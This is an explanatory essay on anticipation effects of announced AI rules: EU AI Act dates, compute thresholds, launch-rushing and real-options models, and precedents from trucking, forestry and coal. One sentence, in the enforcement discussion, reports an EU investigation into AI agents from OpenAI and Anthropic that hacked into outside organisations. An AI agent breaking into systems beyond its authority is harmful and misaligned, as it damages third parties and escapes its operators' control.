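# Announcing AI Rules and Safety Commitments in Advance: Rushing, Gaming and Credibility

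## What changes when an AI rule is announced before it applies

Most AI rules reach developers in stages. A government publishes a proposal, legislators agree on a text, the duties begin months or years later, and the power to punish violations may begin later still. AI companies do something similar when they publicly promise to have certain safeguards in place before they train or release a more capable model. Either way, developers know what is coming and can act on it before it binds them. An anticipation effect is a change in behaviour caused by a rule or promise that people expect but that is not yet binding.

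Announcing an AI rule before it applies can make developers safer or make them hurry, and sometimes it does both to the same company. Notice gives a developer time to hire evaluators and write documentation, but the developer also knows exactly when complying with the rule will start to add costs.

The European Union's AI Act is a good example because its dates are years apart and most have now passed. One chapter covers general-purpose models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks), such as the models behind chatbots.

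### The dates of a rule

Lead time is the time between a rule's announcement and its application date, when its duties begin. The announcement is harder to date than the application. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, traces how the EU AI Act came to include rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, with no separate regime for these models. Member states agreed in late 2022 that providers of such systems should carry some duties, the European Parliament proposed a tiered regime in June 2023, and negotiators reached a deal that December. A developer who followed the talks therefore had about twenty months' notice of the outline before the rules applied.

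Developers had far less notice of the details. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document listing measures that satisfy the law, came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) followed on 18 July, fifteen days before the duties began. The guidelines contain a numerical threshold that helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission had consulted on a lower threshold that spring, then raised it after concluding that some of its reference models were academic and non-profit research projects that the Act should not cover. It is therefore useful to check what developers knew at the start of any quoted lead time.

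The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* separates the three later dates, which people often run together:

| Date | Stage | What changes for a developer of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Political agreement | The outline of the duties is public |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | The Act is law, but the model duties have not begun |
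| 2 August 2025 | Application | New models must comply; the Commission cannot yet punish anyone |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | End of the exemption | Models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply too |

The European Commission wrote in its guidelines that it "cannot take any enforcement actions" in the first year after the duties began to apply, but that companies had to meet them anyway. A company that was training one of the largest models on 2 August 2025 and planned to release it in the EU had two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission also wrote that from August 2026 it would fine providers "not fully compliant on that date". On that wording, a provider could apparently fall short for eleven months, comply by the end of July 2026 and avoid a fine.

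During that year, the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these models, had no power to compel providers to answer it. It did hold what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it received information from providers and pressed them to improve how they assess and reduce risks. Uuk's description of the duties as "without teeth" for that year is therefore fair as a legal point, but slightly too strong as an account of what happened.

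The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked into outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). A year earlier, the Office could have asked for more, but the companies could have declined without risking a fine.

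The last date in the table belongs to an exemption for existing systems, a clause that frees products already on the market from a new rule, for good or for a set time. A model on sale on 1 August 2025 got two years to comply. A model that reached the market on 3 August got none. The Commission does not even require providers of the older models to retrain them where that is impossible or would burden the provider disproportionately, so long as they disclose and justify the gap. (High-risk systems, such as hiring tools, have a separate and looser exemption.)

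### Four ways to respond

A developer who learns of a coming rule has roughly four options, and can mix them.

- Preparing early means doing what the rule will require before anyone can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all signed the Code of Practice before the Commission could fine anybody.
- Rushing means bringing a launch, purchase or training run forward so that it happens before the application date. A company with a release planned for September 2025 could have launched in July and gained two years.
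- Threshold avoidance means designing a product or training run to fall just below the level at which a rule applies. A developer might stop a training run at nine-tenths of the computing total that triggers the EU's heaviest duties.
- Waiting means putting off the work to see whether the rule survives. A vendor of hiring software that did nothing about the EU duties due in August 2026 guessed right, because legislators moved them to December 2027 in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

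Regulators hope companies will prepare early, but signing the Code is weaker evidence of preparation than it appears. Signing takes little work compared with running the evaluations, and under the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Even so, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

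Early notice could backfire if developers rush to launch before a rule applies, since the obvious way to launch sooner is to test less. Under the EU rules, the incentive to rush is probably weaker than the two-year gap suggests, because the exemption covers only one model. The developer's next model falls under the rule, so the company needs compliance staff and procedures anyway. Rushing only spares it from doing the compliance work for a model that may be obsolete by 2027. The gain is larger when that particular model would be hard to bring into compliance, for instance because the company cannot reconstruct where its training data came from. The Commission also eased the pressure of the deadline by inviting companies with models in training on 2 August 2025 to say how and when they would comply, and by promising "particular consideration" to those releasing their first model in the most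 heavily regulated class.

Threshold avoidance is harder to judge. The rule has worked if the smaller model is less dangerous, whatever the developer's motive, but not if the developer has found a way to get the same capability while staying below the threshold. Waiting is very hard to detect before the rule applies, because a company that is waiting looks much like one that is preparing quietly.

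### Training compute

How to avoid a threshold depends on what it measures. For general-purpose models, that is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), and the figure is a total for the whole training run, not the speed of the computers.

One Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers have used for AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that rate, 10,000 of them would need a little over five weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

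The Commission accepts two ways of estimating the total. A developer can work from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed in operations per second, and U the share of that peak they actually achieve. Or the developer can work from the model. For many large language models the total is close to

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Either estimate may be off by 30 per cent.

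In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later rescinded, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

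People fear what a model can do, but Heim and Koessler give mostly practical reasons for basing rules on the number of operations used to train it. More compute has tended to mean more capability. The number is easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing the model. Because it tracks cost, small developers are left alone. Most important for a rule with a long lead time, a developer can estimate the number before training begins, so a company planning next year's model can work out which duties it will face and budget for them. If the duties depended on a test of dangerous capabilities, the company couldn't be sure of them until the model existed.

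The same predictability lets a developer aim just below the threshold. Heim and Koessler think this is mostly self-defeating, since training with less compute generally produces a weaker and so less risky model. That holds for a given design and training method, but less well when a developer can gain capability in other ways. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The Commission counts some of this extra work, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, but it leaves out the compute used for the "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains one model to imitate another. A distilled model can therefore owe much of its ability to compute that isn't counted in its total.

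A fixed compute threshold also starts to go out of date before it applies. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year since 2010. On that trend, the compute used in a typical large training run would have quadrupled between the Act's entry into force and the start of the model duties, so a threshold that initially covered a few models would cover many more by the time the duties applied. They recommend using compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and using evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs.

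### Whether developers believe the rule

How a developer responds to an announced rule depends on whether it expects the rule to take effect. Preparing costs money now, while ignoring the rule costs money only if it takes effect and somebody enforces it. Credibility is the degree to which others expect an announced rule or promise to be carried out as stated. A rule that developers believe in changes their behaviour before it applies. A rule that nobody expects to survive changes little, because preparing for it looks wasteful and there is no reason to rush to beat the deadline.

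Developers who believe a rule will take effect are less likely to wait, but what they do instead depends on the rule's design. If it generously exempts existing products, some developers have a reason to rush products out before it applies. If it has no such exemption, and a threshold they can't easily stay below, preparing is about the only sensible option. So a regulator who makes a rule more believable without changing anything else about it may get more rushing as well as more safety.

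Developers had mixed evidence about whether the AI Act's announced dates would hold. In 2026 the European Union kept the dates for general-purpose models but postponed the main high-risk duties, in an amendment that took effect six days before many of those duties were due to begin. The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

There were also doubts about enforcement. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that would evaluate models had 36 people, although the AI Office as a whole had more than 125 by Uuk's count. The Next Web noted that President Trump had threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law. A developer could expect leniency because of the threat, or strict enforcement because of the fine. Constantin reports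 that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers models still in testing, so a company may expect the rule to be enforced but think it doesn't apply to its own models.

One episode looks like an anticipation effect. The EU had asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months, and the company agreed in June 2026, about two months before the Commission gained the power to require it. The approaching date may have helped, but so may many other factors, and one case isn't enough to tell which mattered.

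### A government's rule and a company's promise

When a government announces a rule, it makes the commitment and developers have to change their behaviour. Developers may wonder whether the legislature will postpone the rule or the regulator will fail to enforce it. When a company makes a promise about its own conduct, the company that might back out also bears the burden of keeping the promise. One example is a scaling policy, a published statement of which safeguards the company will have in place before it trains or releases more capable models. Governments, customers, employees and rival companies have good reason to doubt such a promise, because a company may benefit from making it now but find that keeping it is no longer in its interest when the time comes. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

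The four responses also look different when a company sets its own deadline. The company has no need to rush, because it can choose a date after its planned launch. It can also write a threshold that its next model will just miss. Rivals are the ones who wait, holding back their own safeguards until they see whether the company keeps its word.

The Code of Practice falls between the two kinds. Signing it is voluntary, like publishing a scaling policy, but the AI Office monitors whether signatories follow it, and the European Commission may treat the commitments they have carried out as a reason to lower a fine. A company that leaves the Code must still show the regulator another way of meeting the same legal duties, whereas a company that drops a promise from its own website, when no law requires the safeguard, mostly has to explain itself to people who cannot fine it.

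## Estimating whether developers will act before the date

Before setting an application date, a regulator would like to know how many launches developers will bring forward to beat it. That depends on how much an early launch saves them, how likely they think the rule is to arrive, and how much hurrying costs them. The model below combines these factors using made-up numbers, so it is not suitable for predicting a particular company's launch. It is more useful for seeing which features of a rule encourage rushing and which hardly matter.

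### A model of launch timing

Suppose a developer has chosen the launch date that suits it best, and that date falls g days after a new rule begins to apply. The developer can stick to its plan and comply, or bring the launch forward to just before the rule applies. The model has four other quantities:

- C is the cost of complying for this product.
- p is the chance, in the developer's own estimate, that the rule will apply as announced.
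- q is the share of C that an early launch escapes. It is 1 if the rule exempts existing products for good, and 0 if it doesn't exempt them at all.
- κ (kappa) sets how fast the cost of hurrying grows. Launching g days earlier than planned costs ½κg².

The cost rises with the square of the number of days saved because each extra day is harder to save than the last. A developer can save a week by skipping some polish, but saving two months may mean cutting tests or releasing something half-finished. If κ is $2,000 per day squared, launching 10 days early costs $100,000, 30 days costs $900,000 and 60 days costs $3.6 million.

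Hurrying saves qC if the rule arrives and nothing if it doesn't, so the expected saving is pqC. The developer rushes if

pqC > ½κg²

Solving for g gives the number of days after the application date within which planned launches move forward:

√(2pqC/κ)

If C = $5 million, κ = $2,000, p = 0.8 and q = 1, the expected saving is $4 million and the formula gives a cutoff of 63 days. A developer would rush a launch planned for 50 days after the date, but not one planned for 70 days after it.

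| Chance the rule applies (p) | Share of cost escaped (q) | Expected saving | Launches that move forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | $4 million | Those within 63 days of the date |
| 0.2 | 1 | $1 million | Those within 32 days |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | $1 million | Those within 32 days |
| 0.8 | 0 | Nothing | None |

A developer who rushes has no reason to launch earlier than necessary, so launches cluster just before the date and leave a gap after it. If developers had planned one launch a week, about nine launches would move ahead of the date in the first case, and all of those products would escape the rule.

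A developer can't wait until the day before the deadline to start rushing, so it has to decide while the outcome is still uncertain. Its decision therefore depends heavily on p. A vendor that rushed out a hiring tool to beat the EU's August 2026 deadline would have spent extra money and gained nothing, because legislators postponed the deadline.

### Credibility and exemptions

The first two rows of the table show how much credibility can increase rushing when an early launch brings an exemption. A regulator who persuades developers that a rule is 80 per cent likely to apply, when they had thought it 20 per cent likely, doubles the period from which they bring launches forward to escape it. Without an exemption, no launches move for this reason, even if the regulator raises p to 1. It therefore makes sense to settle what happens to existing products before trying to make the date believable.

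Most exemptions are partial, so q has to be calculated. Under the EU's two-year exemption for older general-purpose models, an early launch only postpones the cost. For a developer that can earn 10 per cent a year on its money, paying two years late is worth about 17 per cent of the bill. That makes q about 0.17 and reduces the 63 days to 26.

But a developer that expects to retire the model within the two years will never pay to comply, which pushes q back up towards 1. AI models go out of date quickly, so a two-year exemption may be worth nearly as much to their developers as a permanent one.

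Some costs lower q again because a company can't avoid them by rushing out one model. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the non-profit The Future Society, estimated what the developer of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would spend to comply with the European Parliament's draft rules, which were stricter than the other versions then under negotiation. Internal evaluations would take five extra staff four months and cost a little under €500,000. Outside evaluators would cost about €138,000, and technical documentation and a quality management system another €360,000. Most of that €360,000 is for the quality management system, which the company would need for its next model anyway. On those figures, a developer that rushed out one model could avoid at most about two-thirds of the total cost.

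### When competition matters more than compliance

A serious objection is that the companies building the most capable models already launch about as early as they can, because their rivals do. If so, a modest compliance cost would bring their launches forward very little.

The available cost estimates support the objection. The Future Society estimated compliance at 0.42 per cent of the total investment in a 10²⁵ FLOP model and 0.07 per cent for one ten times larger. For a 10²⁴ FLOP model, which falls below the threshold for the EU's heaviest duties, the estimate was 1.34 per cent. These are rough figures from 2023, and the law that passed differs from the draft, but the conclusion would hold even if they were several times too low.

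The compliance bill is small relative to a large developer's revenue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026, or about $178 million a day. The $5 million compliance bill in the example equals about 40 minutes of that revenue. A delay would forgo only part of the daily total, however, because a company keeps most of its revenue while customers wait for a new model. If the new model would add only 1 per cent to revenue, each day of delay would cost about $1.8 million, and the compliance bill would equal the cost of about three days' delay.

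For a company like this, κ = $2,000 is far too low. A developer in a race has already used up the easy ways of launching sooner, and many paying customers will notice if it releases a faulty model. Suppose κ is $2 million, so that launching ten days early costs $100 million, a little over half a day's revenue at Anthropic's rate. With p = 0.8 and q = 1, the 63 days fall to two.

Developers do seem to move launch dates in response to rivals. In December 2025, TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* reported that OpenAI had brought its next model forward from later that month in response to Google's Gemini 3. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after the previous version. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters not to see it as a direct response to Google, according to Fortune (2025). Her denial is hard to reconcile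 with the "code red" that chief executive Sam Altman had issued after Google's release, delaying other projects. Whatever the reason, the launch moved by a few weeks at most, without any prompting from regulation.

Anthropic faced similar pressure in September 2026. The Straits Times, citing three unnamed sources, reported that the company was considering a launch to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, days after its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. One source said a safety evaluation of the model was part of the discussion. The cost of complying with regulation was not among the considerations reported.

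The objection is convincing for a handful of companies with billions in revenue, facing a rule that costs them money. It is much weaker for smaller firms that sell regulated products. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 per cent to development costs. It argues that costs this high give firms a reason to look for ways around the rules while obeying their letter. According to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that bringing a high-risk system into compliance would cost roughly $600,000, plus another $100,000 a year.

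Consider a small vendor of hiring software with a first-year bill of $700,000. Its launches are small affairs, so let κ be $200, which makes launching ten days early cost $10,000. With p = 0.8 and q = 1, launches within 75 days of the date move forward. The vendor's bill is a seventh of the frontier developer's $5 million, but the rule shifts its plans by weeks instead of a couple of days. (A small vendor may also have nobody to spare for hurrying, which would raise κ.)

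The objection also weakens when a rule delays a launch. Suppose a regulator requires two months of outside testing before launch. At $1.8 million a day, the delay costs the large developer about $107 million, and with κ still at $2 million, launches within about nine days of the date move forward. A government can also ask for delay directly. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to let officials approve access customer by customer. Such a request matters far more to a frontier developer than the price of documentation. Estimates of C for a large company should therefore start with the days of delay and treat staff costs as negligible.

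For everyone else the staff costs matter, and estimates of them are poor. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) looks at a proposed American rule that would have made developers of the largest models report to the government every quarter. The official estimate comes to 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies, which would cost each company roughly $33,500 even if lawyers on about $100 an hour did all the work. An executive at a cryptocurrency payments company put the annual cost at between $570,000 and $815,500.

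Rinehart, who thinks official figures tend to be too low, asked three chatbots to estimate the first year's hours and got answers between 280 and 1,140. One answer was below the official figure, so the exercise does little to settle whether that figure is too low.

These errors have less effect on the result because the formula takes a square root. The highest cost estimate is about 24 times the lowest, but the resulting number of days is only about five times as large. A mistake about q can matter more, since developers don't rush at all if q = 0. Better evidence on the size of the effect comes from trucking, forestry and coal, where people have faced such deadlines before, and will eventually come from AI release dates.

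### Waiting to see whether the rule survives

Developers can also respond to an uncertain rule by waiting, which can be sensible even for a company that fully intends to obey. The reasoning comes from real-options theory, which the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck did much to develop. The theory treats the chance to invest later as something valuable that a firm gives up when it invests now.

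Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will go to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the factory's sales are worth $1,100 on average, so building it now yields an expected profit of $300.

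But the firm can wait a year and build only if the price has gone up. It then gets a factory worth $1,650 for $800, a profit of $850. The chance of this is one in two, and the profit comes a year later, so waiting is worth $386 today. The firm should wait, even though building now is profitable. Building now would be the better choice only if the factory cost less than $642.

The example has this result because the firm can't get its $800 back and can put off the decision. Both are usually true of compliance work. A company can't resell a completed risk assessment if legislators drop the rule, and it can often start the work later, though at a higher cost.

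Suppose preparing early costs a developer $5 million, and waiting until the rule is certain costs $7 million because the developer has to hire consultants at short notice. The developer pays the $5 million whether or not the rule applies, but pays the $7 million only if it does. If p is the probability that the rule applies, waiting costs $7 million × p on average. Leaving interest aside, the developer should prepare early if p is above 5/7, or about 0.71. For example, waiting costs $5.6 million on average at p = 0.8, so it is better to prepare early, but at p = 0.5 the average falls to $3.5 million and it is better to wait.

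Here credibility helps the regulator, provided that developers can't gain an exemption by launching early. In that case, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 leads the developer in this example to prepare, without changing any launch dates.

Developers can also have good reason to wait when they are sure a rule will apply but unsure what it will require. A developer that wrote its documentation a year before the EU's Code of Practice came out risked having to rewrite it.

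Pindyck notes that waiting loses its appeal when a rival might enter the market first. This gives AI developers a strong reason to hurry a launch but little reason to hurry compliance, since few companies win customers by finishing risk assessments before their competitors. A developer acting in its own interest could therefore bring a launch forward and put off its safety paperwork.

Pindyck argued that if governments want firms to invest, stable and credible policy may matter more than tax breaks, which may have to be huge to have much effect when firms are very uncertain. The argument was mostly theoretical, as Pindyck acknowledged, and it was unclear how large the effects were in practice. Constructing an example in which a firm gains by waiting is much easier than finding out how many companies are actually waiting, or how long they would wait.

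### A survey experiment with managers

There is some experimental evidence on how companies react to news of AI rules, although it comes from managers who use AI rather than from companies that develop it. For *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) surveyed American managers online in August 2019. They received 2,610 responses and kept 1,245, after dropping people who weren't managers, worked at businesses with fewer than 50 employees, admitted to not paying full attention or finished implausibly fast. The managers worked in health care, retail and wholesale, or the automotive and transport industries.

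Everyone read a paragraph about companies adopting AI. The researchers then split the managers at random into five groups of roughly equal size. A control group read about bias, safety and transparency with no mention of regulation. The other four groups each read about a different kind of rule:

- a general AI law, based on the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, that would make firms disclose their AI systems and those systems' effects to a government agency
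- the approach of their own industry's regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration for health care
- existing law, such as liability for negligence and the ban on discrimination in hiring
- California's new privacy law, due to take effect in January 2020

Most of the texts about new rules said the rules would take effect in 2020, so these managers were reacting to rules only months away. The researchers then asked the managers how many business processes they would use AI in over the following year, with answers ranging from none to ten or more. The average answer was 3.4. Reading about the general AI law lowered it by 0.55, or about 16 per cent.

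The effect varied a good deal. For the industry regulators, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Retail managers cut their plans by 23 to 28 per cent whichever text they read, while automotive managers showed no significant change. Most of the drop came from firms with revenue under $10 million, which fits the idea that compliance costs burden small companies more.

Managers didn't plan to spend significantly less on AI overall. Reading about the general law raised the share of the AI budget they planned to spend on developing strategy by 3 percentage points, from an average of about 15 per cent, mostly by taking from staff training and purchases of AI software. Managers who read about any of the four kinds of rule also put more weight on safety and accidents. The published version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar,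 Larsen and colleagues, 2022), presents this as a trade-off between attention to ethical issues and willingness to adopt AI.

Managers seem to be both preparing and waiting, since they think harder about a technology and use it in fewer places. But the third text, which described laws already in force and gave no future date, lowered adoption plans at least as much as the general AI law did. Some of the effect must therefore come from reminding managers that they could be sued, rather than from anticipation of a new rule.

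The managers also reported only their intentions, as Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* acknowledges. A manager who has just read a paragraph about regulation may answer cautiously and then buy the software anyway.

The experiment provides no estimate of rushing, since managers reported how much AI they would use in the coming year, not whether they would buy it before the rule began. It also didn't vary how likely the rule was to take effect or whether existing systems would be exempt. A regulator could adapt the design fairly cheaply by describing the same rule to AI developers with different odds of taking effect and different exemptions, then asking when they would launch. Developers would have a reason to slant their answers if they thought the regulator would use them to write the exemption, so it would be better for an outside researcher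 to ask.

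## What other industries did when rules were announced early

American haulage firms knew about six years ahead that new truck engines would become more expensive in 2007, and many bought trucks early. Power companies had four years' warning of a limit on sulphur pollution, and some switched to cleaner coal before they had to. Some landowners felled trees to keep an endangered bird away. Economists have studied all three cases. The responses differed greatly, mostly for reasons a regulator could have spotted beforehand.

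### Trucks before new engine standards

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed a rule that cut the soot and nitrogen oxides allowed from new heavy-truck engines by about 90%, starting with model-year 2007. The rule didn't apply to older trucks, so firms could avoid paying for the new equipment by buying early. The EPA expected the rule to add $3,230 to a truck's price and $4,600 to its lifetime operating costs. Manufacturers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000, on trucks that could cost well over $100,000.

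Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, looked for rushing in monthly US sales of the heaviest class of truck between 1991 and 2015. They estimated how sales normally vary with oil prices, economic output, the year and the season, then compared this pattern with actual sales around July 2007, which they treat as the start of the rule. In the seven months before, firms bought about 4,450 more trucks a month than expected, or roughly 31,000 early purchases in total. Average sales over the whole period were 14,367 a month. In the seven months after, firms bought about 5,200 fewer trucks a month than expected. The difference in size between the surge and the slump could be chance.

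The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The estimated surge shrinks to about 2,250 trucks a month with a five-month window instead of a seven-month one, and grows to nearly 7,400 with a six-month window. Oil prices were moving sharply at the time, and the statistics can't fully separate their effect from that of the rule. There was also no good comparison country, since Canada adopted the same standards at the same time and Mexico followed one model-year later.

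Firms had six years' notice, but truck purchases surged only in the last months, probably because buying early ties up money. A firm that can earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere gives up about $830 for each month it buys a $100,000 truck before needing it. If buying before the rule takes effect saves $3,230, that covers buying about four months early, while a saving of $10,000 covers a year. Five more years of notice would not change this calculation.

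Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins also explain why a firm might buy a truck before it needs one. Once the rule raises the price of new trucks, firms buy fewer, so freight capacity shrinks and freight rates rise. A truck bought just before the rule earns those higher rates but was bought at the old price. Firms anticipate this, so they keep buying early until the extra trucks temporarily lower freight rates enough to offset the later gain.

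Those low rates make the oldest trucks unprofitable, so their owners scrap them sooner. The oldest trucks also tend to be the dirtiest. Rushing therefore delays clean engines but removes some of the worst old ones, so in theory it could either raise or lower pollution overall.

An earlier round of standards produced a similar pattern. The EPA had brought forward its 2004 diesel standards. *Strategic Behaviors Toward Environmental Regulation* (Lam and Bausell, 2007) used US and Canadian production figures from 1992 to 2003 and found that manufacturers built 20 to 23 per cent more heavy trucks in the six months before the compliance date. Truck makers evidently had room to raise output at short notice.

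Not everyone accepts that these surges were large, or that the standards caused them. ERM (2022), a consultancy, compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks around the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014, and concluded that sales and production generally did not fit a pattern of a rush followed by a slump. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had considered using light vehicles as a comparison but rejected them, because fuel prices and the economy affect family cars and freight trucks differently. Their objection seems right, so ERM's result is weaker evidence against rushing than it first appears.

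At the other extreme, NADA, the American vehicle dealers' association, cites a survey by another consultancy, NERA, that puts early purchases before the 2007 standards at 104,077, counting from 2005. That is more than three times the figure from the sales data. NADA has reason to prefer a high number, because dealers suffer when sales surge and then collapse.

Some dealers chose not to stock up on trucks with old engines. Jim Maddox, who ran a truck dealership in Memphis, told the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking that the company had considered doubling its stock of them during an earlier round, but decided that the cost of financing unsold trucks would wipe out the gain. Business then slowed, so a dealer who had stocked up would have paid financing costs for longer than planned.

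The truck standards planned for 2027 offer some evidence on credibility. In March 2025 the EPA announced that it was reconsidering its greenhouse-gas rule for trucks and re-evaluating its rule on nitrogen oxides. Clean Trucking's *EPA's regulatory rollback would weaken 2027 pre-buy* (2025) reported that doubt about the rules was likely to reduce early buying, as the launch-timing model would predict. Tariffs that might add more than $30,000 to a truck's price further complicated the forecast.

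Some fleets bought early anyway. Brent Hickman, who manages equipment for the fuel retailer Pilot, told Heavy Duty Trucking that manufacturers had already put the research and technology in place, and that "the 2027 emission standards are going to happen". Another person in the article expected only a limited "strategic prebuy" in the second half of 2026. These are opinions rather than sales figures. But as Hickman's reasoning illustrates, buyers may keep believing in a rule that the government has begun to question if suppliers have already spent the money to comply.

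### Landowners who cut their trees early

The US Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to damage a protected animal's habitat, but on private land this applies only where the animal lives. The red-cockaded woodpecker, a protected species, prefers to nest in pines more than 70 years old and may travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. Under federal guidelines from 1985, an owner whose land attracted a colony had to protect 60 to 300 acres for it. Sparing 200 acres of mature pine cost an estimated $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. An owner with suitable trees but no woodpeckers could legally cut down every tree.

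The Endangered Species Act was already in force, so landowners had no start date to act before. But its restrictions might apply to a particular forest the next year or never, and the risk was higher if woodpeckers lived nearby. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, used this difference in risk to look for early cutting. They counted the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each of 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina, which surveyors had visited in 1984 and 1990. Owners had harvested 385 of the plots between the two visits.

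Lueck and Michael estimated that a 50-year-old stand had a 44.1 per cent chance of being harvested if there were no woodpeckers within 15 miles, and a 50.9 per cent chance if there were 171 colonies within that distance, which was typical of the area where the birds were most common. These estimates allow for the value of the timber, the age and type of the trees and the quality of the land. Owners in areas with many woodpeckers also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger than owners in areas with few.

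Averages like these can hide large changes by a few people. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that most owners changed nothing and a few changed a lot. If a tenth of owners cut their trees at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years. Ben Cone, a North Carolina landowner who became well known for fighting the wildlife agency, had shortened his harvest cycle from 80 years to 40.

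The statistical evidence is decent but not overwhelming. The results for 10 and 15 miles pass the usual significance test only in its more lenient, one-sided form, and the result for 5 miles fails even that. Lueck and Michael suggest that some owners very close to woodpeckers couldn't cut their trees because their plots were already under restrictions. They estimate that early cutting in the Sandhills, a region with 371 colonies, removed enough habitat for 21 to 67 colonies between 1984 and 1990.

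Rushing cost landowners little, which probably explains much of what happened. The best age to cut southern pine for timber income alone is about 30 to 35 years. Owners who let trees grow older were usually giving up money for hunting or scenery, so cutting sooner than planned raised their timber income. The cost of hurrying could therefore be negative, unlike in the launch-timing model, and even a modest risk of regulation was enough to make an owner cut.

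The rush seems to have faded once the restrictions became milder. Lueck and Michael (2004) again found early cutting in data from the 1980s, but little evidence of it in the 1990s. In 1992 the wildlife agency drafted guidance that roughly halved the acreage an owner had to protect. In 1995 it introduced a "Safe Harbor" programme. Owners who agreed to look after the woodpeckers they already had would face no further restrictions if more arrived. The timing is consistent with these changes having reduced early cutting, but doesn't prove that they did. On national forests in the Pacific Northwest, where the government owned the trees, protecting the spotted owl reduced logging, as the law intended.

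In other cases, landowners reacted faster to announcements. In early 1999 North Carolina regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, and within a few months landowners had drained 15 to 20 times as much as they normally did in a year, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) found that after the government published a map of proposed habitat for a protected species, owners of land on the map developed it about a year sooner than they otherwise would have. The land also fell in value when the map came out.

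Sometimes people act before the map is out. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes how residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, also in North Carolina, began felling mature pines after officials told them that mapmakers were looking for woodpecker habitat. Reason is a libertarian magazine that tends to oppose such rules, but the story matches the statistical studies. If a regulator announces that it is deciding whom to cover, some people will act first when doing so can change the decision.

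### Coal before the Acid Rain Program

The theory behind the third case predicts that announcing a limit on pollution can increase pollution until the limit begins. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this the green paradox. Suppose a coal owner learns that a limit will make coal harder to sell in five years. Coal left in the ground is now worth less, so the owner digs up and sells more of it today. Other owners do the same, the price falls, and power stations burn more coal. Emissions rise before the limit begins, even though the power stations' operators were not trying to beat the deadline.

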